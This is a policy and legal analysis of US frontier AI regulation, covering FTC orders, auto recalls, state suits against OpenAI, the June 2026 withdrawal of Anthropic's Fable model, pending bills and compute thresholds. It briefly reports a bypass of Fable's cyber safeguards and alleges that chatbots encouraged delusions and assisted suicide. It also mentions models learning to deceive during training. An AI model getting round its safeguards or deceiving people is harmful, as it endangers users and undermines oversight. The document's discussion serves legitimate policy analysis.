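The FTC has used the same method on AI. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on users' pictures without proper consent, to delete the resulting models as well as the pictures. In 2023 it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. If it uses a similar system after that, it must test the system before deployment, keep monitoring it,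 and shut it down if it cannot control the risks. These duties closely resemble the testing and monitoring that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for frontier models, but no other retailer has to follow them.

Policy made this way can also be reversed quickly. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had been legally inadequate and that the order burdened AI innovation. To repeal a rule, the FTC would have had to go through notice and comment again.

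*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) showed that an order can also be too vague to enforce. An employee at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the personal details of about 9,300 patients. After LabMD refused to settle, the FTC ordered it to set up a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, much the same wording that other companies had accepted for years. A federal appeals court threw the order out because it did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything in particular. The court reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order, each side would bring an expert with a different view of what was reasonable, and a judge would have no way to choose between them. The FTC responded with more detailed orders, which it said in 2020 required specific safeguards such as access controls and encryption.

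An order telling an AI developer to run a "reasonable" safety programme would invite the same challenge. For the order to survive, the agency would have to specify which dangerous capabilities to test for, how often, and what to do with the results. That would take most of the work of writing a safety standard, yet the order would bind only one developer. The FTC's powers also suit consumer harm better than catastrophic risk. The FTC could plausibly bring a case against a developer that falsely advertised its safety tests. If the developer had promised no tests, the FTC would have to show that their absence was likely to cause substantial injury, which is hard before anything has gone wrong.

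### From car standards to recalls

The US auto-safety regulator had the power to write standards but largely stopped using it. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 so that experts could make manufacturers build safer cars, instead of leaving crashes to the police and the courts. The agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its first standards within months. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by the law professor Jerry Mashaw and the lawyer David Harfst, describes how NHTSA had turned by the mid-1970s from setting standards for new designs to ordering recalls, in which a manufacturer has to notify owners of a defect and repair it.

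Mashaw and Harfst put much of the blame on the courts. Manufacturers challenged the important standards, and judges examined the agency's technical reasoning closely. In 1972 a court accepted that NHTSA could require technology that did not yet exist, but it blocked the rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. NHTSA had begun work on that rule in 1969, and a version finally took effect with 1987 models. The agency had a much easier time defending recalls in court. In a 1975 case about truck wheels made for General Motors, the court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause.

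Politics also favored recalls over design standards. NHTSA had let manufacturers meet its restraint rule with a device that stopped a car from starting until the front-seat occupants had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress prohibited the agency from requiring it. The same law made manufacturers repair recalled cars for free. More broadly, Mashaw and Harfst argue that recalls fit American legal culture because they make a company fix its own faulty product, whereas a design standard restricts companies that have done nothing wrong.

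They thought the change was bad for safety. Defects cause only a small share of crashes, many owners never bring their cars in for repair, and a successful repair only makes a car as safe as its designers intended. They found little evidence that recalls had saved many lives, while the early standards had produced clear benefits. Later research supports their view of standards more firmly than their view of recalls. NHTSA's Charles Kahane estimated in 2015 that safety technologies associated with its standards had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That total includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before they had to, so not all of it is due to the standards. Recalls do seem to have some effect, since the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva found in 2011 that when the recall rate for a car model rose by 10%, its accidents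 fell by roughly 1%.

Recalls should work better for AI in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or repair it for every user within hours, without having to track down owners. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, which users can download and keep. But a recall requires someone to decide what counts as a defect. The government could count breakages in truck wheels, but a frontier model's safeguards all fail occasionally, and there is no agreed failure rate that makes the model defective. That was the central dispute when the US government first forced a frontier model off the market, in June 2026.

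### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can also bring cases, usually under state consumer-protection statutes. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

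These suits concern harm to individual users, not catastrophic risk, but they could still lead to something like a general rule. In 1998 a settlement between 46 states and the largest cigarette companies restricted tobacco advertising across the country without an act of Congress. But that settlement covered most of an industry, while one with OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to design their chatbots differently.

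### The June 2026 order and the Fable withdrawal

The federal government's main step in 2026 was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It was meant to be voluntary for developers. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test for which models count as "covered frontier models", with the National Security Agency having the final say. Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the provision authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

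A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy raised this with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day.

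On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable. He warned that it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored it on July 1.

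Officials and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company heard nothing about a national-security threat until the government gave it 90 minutes to act. Even by the officials' account, only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter.

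They also disagree about the danger. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Nearly 80 security professionals wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named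 the models it tested, whereas the government has published no comparable evidence.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence from now on. The Commerce Department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it is doubtful that they can cover the use of a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet restricted foreign nationals from every country. The regulations also treat showing technology to a foreigner as an export only if it amounts to a "release", and someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's code or weights. Legion LegalTech, a US company, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down.

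### Unpublished criteria and formal approval

The government had defensible reasons for moving fast. Anyone could use Fable, so if the bypass had been as serious as officials believed, attackers could have exploited it while an agency was still drafting a rule. A public explanation might have taught more people how to do it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. He added that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

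The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued after Fable's return that the White House had created "a licensing system in disguise", which was worse than an open one because it was informal. Cato also opposes formal approval for AI, but it argues that an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasoning and allow appeals.

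The record supports Cato on warning and reasons. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before release, but still could not have known that a narrow bypass would be grounds for withdrawal. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. In *Chenery*, by contrast, the SEC could announce a new principle in a single case but had to give reasons that a court could check.

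It is harder to judge whether the government treated developers equally. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. This doesn't prove retaliation, but without published criteria, the government could not easily show that it would have treated another developer the same way.

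A customer did sue, so Cato overstates its case when it calls the process "essentially undisputable". But Congress has exempted export controls from the statute that ordinarily governs judicial review of agency decisions, so the grounds for a challenge are narrower. Anthropic itself got its models back by negotiating.

Cato's comparison is weakest on delay. Fable was unavailable for under three weeks, while the FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. A formal system that slow would have kept Fable off the market for much longer, although customers could have planned for it. A faster formal system might avoid both the long delay and the unpredictability, but we can't tell from the Fable episode whether one would work.

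Fable also does not test unpublished criteria, because no criteria existed yet. The agencies still had seven weeks to finish the framework that the June order called for, and Lutnick relied on export law instead. The better test began in August, when Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had said the framework was complete but would not be released. Companies at the August meeting were not allowed to photograph the framework. It reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, without clearly defining the term. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler had told the House committee in July that developers now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's process.

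Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a published list of the hacking tasks in the government's test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. These concerns don't apply to which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts, what kind of finding justifies a withdrawal, or how a company can contest one. The government could publish this information and keep the test questions classified. Until it does, other developers cannot learn from the framework's decisions the way companies learned from the FTC's settlements.

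## Finding the legal power to write a standard

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced in October, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI that authorises such a demand, so if a developer refused, the government would have to find its authority in an older law. An agency writing a safety standard would face the same problem, because courts set aside rules that go beyond the powers Congress has given the agency.

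### Why older statutes are a weak basis

In October 2023, President Biden tried to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put general duties on frontier developers. His order made companies report to the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The provision Biden used lets the government collect information about the country's industrial base, but it contains nothing about requiring companies to take precautions.

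The other possible sources of authority fit no better. Export-control law, which Lutnick used against Fable, is mainly about transfers to foreigners, so it is an awkward basis for testing requirements that apply regardless of who the customers are. The FTC can write rules against unfair or deceptive practices, but only through a slow special procedure. In 2024 it tried a broader approach, using a 1914 statute to ban most non-compete clauses in employment contracts, but a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect.

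Two Supreme Court decisions have made this kind of borrowing riskier. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, so an agency has to persuade them that its reading is the best one.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The EPA relied on a little-used provision that let it choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of such economic and political significance. It held that the phrase was too vague to provide that authorisation.

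The Court similarly limited the president's power in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding that a 1977 emergency statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, which suggests that an agency that relies on a broad reading of an old law could lose even before judges who dislike the doctrine.

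A rule that decided whether companies could release their most valuable products would very likely count as a major question, but a modest reporting rule might not. So an agency working from old statutes might be able to require developers to report what they are doing, but it would struggle to set binding standards for them.

### What a new statute can settle

Congress can answer the major questions objection by stating plainly that an agency may regulate frontier models. Under *Loper Bright*, it can also give the agency discretion by expressly letting it define a term or do what it considers "appropriate". A court then checks only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that authority and reasoned properly. Without such wording, the court decides for itself what the statute means.

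Congress can let an agency write rules only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, although the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a statute that lets the Federal Communications Commission charge telephone companies whatever is "sufficient" to support service for rural and poor customers. The majority thought the statute set out the purpose of the charge and its limits. Three justices dissented, so a carelessly open-ended AI statute would run some risk of being struck down. The FRONTIER Act's loose test, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, is probably specific enough.

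The FCC case is also relevant to the private verifiers that several AI bills would use. A private company had calculated the charges for the FCC, and the Court allowed this because the FCC kept the final decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could report a weakness, recommend a fix and refer a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce, but only the Secretary could suspend the model. A bill that let a private body keep a model off the market on its own would be easier to challenge in court.

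Congress also may not be able to make the regulator independent of the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful consumer-finance agency from dismissal. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Court let the president remove members of two multi-member boards while their lawsuits continued. That December it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, a direct challenge to the 1935 precedent that allows Congress to protect such members. A new AI commission whose members the president could not dismiss would therefore likely face a lawsuit from the start. The main bills avoid this by putting the regulator inside the Commerce Department, but this leaves it open to pressure from the White House.

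### What section 3 of the FRONTIER Act grants

Besides the rules on safety frameworks, section 3 of the July bill would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set conditions for licensing verifiers, including independence from the industry and minimum requirements for their assessments. The Under Secretary would also have to define how large a change to a model or a framework must be to trigger new duties.

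Other rules would be optional. The Under Secretary could set report formats, redaction procedures, and a process for state attorneys general to sign up to receive reports. The Under Secretary could also raise the coverage thresholds, but not lower them.

Many regulatory statutes let the agency make any rule it needs to carry out the law. The U.S. House text includes such a clause only for the verifier scheme. If a new danger appeared, the Under Secretary could change what frameworks must contain, but would have no separate power to ban releasing models with a certain ability.

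The limits of the Under Secretary's power to set "minimum requirements" for a framework are less clear. A framework must explain how the developer identifies the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer", meaning the points at which it considers a model potentially catastrophic. An ambitious Under Secretary might require every developer to set its thresholds at or below a given level. A developer would reply that "utilized by such developer" leaves the choice of thresholds to the company, and that the rules can govern only which subjects the framework covers. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the question without deferring to the Under Secretary.

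The bill's wording is stronger on coverage thresholds, which the Under Secretary would set at the level he or she "determines is best calculated" to capture dangerous models. Courts respect this kind of express grant. The bill gives nobody a similar power to define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", the test on which the verifiers' work depends. The Under Secretary could partly define the phrase through the licensing rules, but a court might still prefer its own reading of the statutory definition. Adding a sentence that authorises the Under Secretary to define acceptable mitigation by rule would largely fix this.

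Section 3 also refers several times to lettered subsections of section 2, such as "subsection (t)", although section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. Courts usually disregard such mistakes, but they are worth correcting in a bill that companies are likely to challenge.

The Act would also take some power away. Under Section 8, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. That would rule out another letter like Lutnick's if the government gave catastrophic risk as its reason. An official who cited a lesser national-security concern could argue that the limit did not apply.

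### Who would hold the power

Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The Constitution lets Congress authorize department heads to appoint "inferior" officers, but principal officers need Senate confirmation. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a health task force were inferior officers because a Cabinet secretary could remove them at will and block their recommendations. The Commerce Secretary could presumably remove the Under Secretary too, but the bill does not expressly let the Secretary review the Under Secretary's rules. Any developer that disliked a rule could therefore argue that the Under Secretary is a principal officer who needed Senate confirmation, though the appointment would probably survive the challenge.

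Rep. Trahan's updated bill would give the power to write the rules to an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. Targeted News Service reported the change from a section-by-section summary her office released on November 19, 2026. The new post ranks below an under secretary, but its holder would have answered senators' questions in public before writing any rules. Confirmation could delay the first rules, because it can take months and the July bill allowed only 180 days to write them.

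On the same day, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promised mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. A discussion draft followed on December 2. It relies heavily on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Hashim and colleagues report that, under the draft, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act lacks these powers.

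In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework under which NIST would work with other agencies to develop "measurable" and enforceable requirements (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met these requirements. NIST has the technical staff for this, but Congress would have to give it a regulator's powers or have another agency turn its work into binding rules. Making NIST a regulator could make companies less willing to share information with it, and NIST has depended on their cooperation.

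Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards licensing, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

| Proposal | Who sets the requirements | Who tests or audits | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | Independent verifiers | Government order against a dangerous model |
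| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department, largely through CAISI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary's decision |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Independent verifiers | Refusal of approval |
| Cantwell framework | NIST, with other agencies | Government and independent experts | Failure to pass an independent audit |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and say that the revised FRONTIER Act has "no binding federal safety standards". That is fair if a standard must specify how safe a model has to be. Safety framework rules like those in the July bill would still bind every large developer, but they would mostly govern how a company manages risk. The SAFE AI Act would grant broader powers, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

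### Rulemaking power in the states

States do not need permission from Congress to regulate AI, and *Loper Bright* does not control how state courts read state statutes. Even so, state legislatures have mostly put frontier AI duties in statutes and given agencies little power to add new ones.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have directed a state agency to write rules updating the bill's coverage thresholds and setting binding requirements for audits. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve those rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

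Its successor, SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, has no such board. The state's technology department reviews the law's definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The emergency services office, which receives incident reports, has a narrow power to make rules accepting compliance with an equivalent federal reporting requirement in place of California's.

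New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act leaves more to an agency. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and IAPP's *The new frontier* says the March 2026 amendment brought it "neatly into alignment with California". New York still set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services with power to write rules under the act. That office is closer than any other state body to the regulator that SB 1047 would have created, although its power comes from a law about transparency and reporting.

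Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction required at the time (Dunne 2026). The legislature imposed that duty directly instead of letting an agency decide whether audits were needed. Direct legislation avoids most disputes about whether an agency exceeded its powers, but the legislature has to amend the law whenever changes in the technology make it outdated.

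### One national rule or a federal minimum

A federal statute can preempt, or displace, state law, but an executive order alone cannot. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, recounts that Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws cited a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes as a problem. The order could direct the Justice Department to sue states but could not repeal their statutes. In July 2025, the Senate had already voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

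Supporters of preemption want a single set of duties for companies that sell the same model everywhere. They also object that large states end up governing the rest. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become "the de facto national standard" because so many AI companies are based there and the market is so large. People in other states can't vote for California's legislators, but they would also be harmed by a catastrophe that California's rules might have prevented.

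State frontier safety laws were not much of a patchwork by late 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the RAISE Act as harmonising directly with SB 53, and Dunne thinks the California, New York and Illinois laws look like an intentionally coordinated set, with shared definitions and core duties. This weakens the case for preemption but does not eliminate it, because other states do not have to copy these three.

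Opponents fear that Congress will pass a weak law and then bar anyone from improving on it. ArcaMax reported that Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the June discussion draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling. The sponsors narrowed the provision before introducing the bill in July, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to it.

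The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and apply general laws, so ordinary negligence suits would remain available. The July version's preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years.

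According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. But those states could argue from the word "new" in section 9 that their existing duties remain. The three areas also don't clearly include a direct ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York gave up. The bill might therefore displace the existing mild state laws yet leave room for states to pass stricter ones, although a court could find that a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

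Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply from enactment, but large developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework or hire an auditor for another year. During that year, states might be unable to enforce their own versions of these duties. Congress could close this gap by displacing each state requirement only once its federal replacement was in force.

By December, the political balance had shifted, and none of the three leading bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would displace stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for her state's own safeguards. A federal minimum gives developers less certainty, because a company that releases one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state. But it limits the damage if the federal rule is too weak, which is a serious possibility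 in a first attempt to regulate such a fast-changing technology.

Dropping preemption may lose votes. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that displaced state laws before he persuaded Trahan. As of December 4, he had not formally joined her revised version, though she said they were still talking.

### The free-speech objection to approval before release

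Any proposal that lets the government keep a model off the market also has to comply with the First Amendment. US courts are most suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop people from publishing something rather than punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security.

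Software has some of the same protection. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before posting encryption code online. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Opponents of licensing argue that a model is also code, and that people use it to write and learn, so an official who blocks a model also restricts its users' speech.

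The usual reply is that the government would be regulating what the model does, not the ideas it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A requirement to withhold a model that gives working instructions for making a pathogen looks similar. The objection is stronger when a developer wants to publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for others to study than when it sells access to a model on its own servers. It would be stronger still if officials could refuse approval because of the political opinions a model expresses.

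Disclosure duties raise a milder problem, since the First Amendment also limits what the government can force companies to say. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A duty to report whether a model passed a test for weapons-related risks should be easier to defend, because such reports are more factual.

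A licensing statute is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it includes procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required that the censor act within a short deadline and bear the burden of proof, and that a court decide promptly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet some of these conditions. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a claim that a particular order suppresses speech.

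## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A duty to test for weapons-related abilities makes sense for OpenAI but not for a hospital that trains a model to read X-rays. Both develop AI, so a safety standard has to define which developers and models it covers. If it covers too many harmless developers, its costs can exceed its benefits, as in the earlier example of a uniform rule. The regulator's few technical experts would also have to spend time on companies that hardly need supervision.

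In November 2026, a California state report recommended baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", according to the Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Read literally, that includes small companies whose models could never cause a catastrophe, so a bill based on the report would need to define the covered companies more narrowly.

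Legislators can define which developers and models are covered by the amount of computing used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, the developer's size, or what people use the model for. California's SB 53 contains a useful checklist for comparing these options. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These points concern workability, so a definition can satisfy all three and still miss the dangerous models.

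### Compute, capability, size and use

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A common estimate for language models is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) in use at each step and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ operations, or roughly three months on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the industry's standard AI chip in 2024.

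Companies budget for large training runs in advance, so they know early whether they will cross a compute threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and that many of the added capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. They recommended using compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and advised regulators to update the threshold and use other measures alongside it.

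A capability threshold would cover any model that reached a set level of ability, such as a certain score on a test of hacking skill. This kind of threshold targets the danger directly, but a company cannot know a model's score before training it. The score also depends on how the test is run. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *More compute, more capability* that letting AI agents use more computing during a test changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A law with a capability threshold would therefore have to specify how much computing a model can use during the test, as well as the score at which the law applies.

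Like negligence liability, such a threshold could discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. They add that regulating frontier AI is partly meant to reveal which dangers are real, and a law that applies only after someone has demonstrated a danger can do little of that.

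Company size is easier to establish because revenue and spending appear in accounts. But size is a poor measure of danger by itself, since a large retailer may spend heavily on AI that only predicts sales. Most proposals therefore combine it with another test or narrowly define which spending counts.

Use-based laws apply when someone uses AI for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a Texas bill of this kind, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, credit and other services, and it defined a "decision" so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media. For catastrophic risk, the larger problem is that the user is often the wrong person to regulate, because terrorists will not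 comply and honest businesses cannot detect that a model learned to deceive people during training.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and the alternatives

The FRONTIER Act determines coverage by training compute and company size. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must then publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. A company at the very large level, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. Companies would repeat the calculation on the first day of each month.

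The leading developers are far above these amounts. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The gap is so large that it hardly matters whether that figure includes the cost of serving customers, which the bill's definition of development spending does not mention.

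California's SB 53 uses the same compute line and classes a developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed a much lower compute line of 10²⁵ operations, and would cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ but has no company size test. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that line poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the line.

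Ball and Ramakrishnan would do without compute altogether. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Four invented companies show how much these choices matter:

| Developer (yearly figures) | FRONTIER Act, large | SB 53, large | Anthropic's proposal | EU presumption | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
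|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major lab: $10 billion revenue, $5 billion AI spending, largest model 5 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: no revenue, $2 billion AI spending, model of 2 × 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-sized lab: $300 million revenue, $600 million AI spending, model of 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Small lab: $20 million revenue, $100 million AI spending, model of 3 × 10²⁵ | No | No | No | Yes | No |

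The start-up escapes the FRONTIER Act's main duties because the bill requires both revenue and spending, and investors can pay for a very large training run long before a company sells anything. Replacing "both" with "either" would close this gap. The major lab escapes because its models are too efficient, which might have seemed far-fetched until December 2026.

### How a compute threshold goes stale

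Most people who worried about compute thresholds in 2024 thought they would cover too much. California's SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics replied that chips would become cheap enough for ordinary companies to afford such training runs, and the legislature limited coverage to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. The same worry applies to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

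Progress in training methods causes the opposite problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used statistics to place models on a single capability scale, even if they had not taken the same tests. Researchers can use such a scale to compare how much computing equally capable models needed in different years, and the paper estimates that this amount falls by a factor of about six each year.

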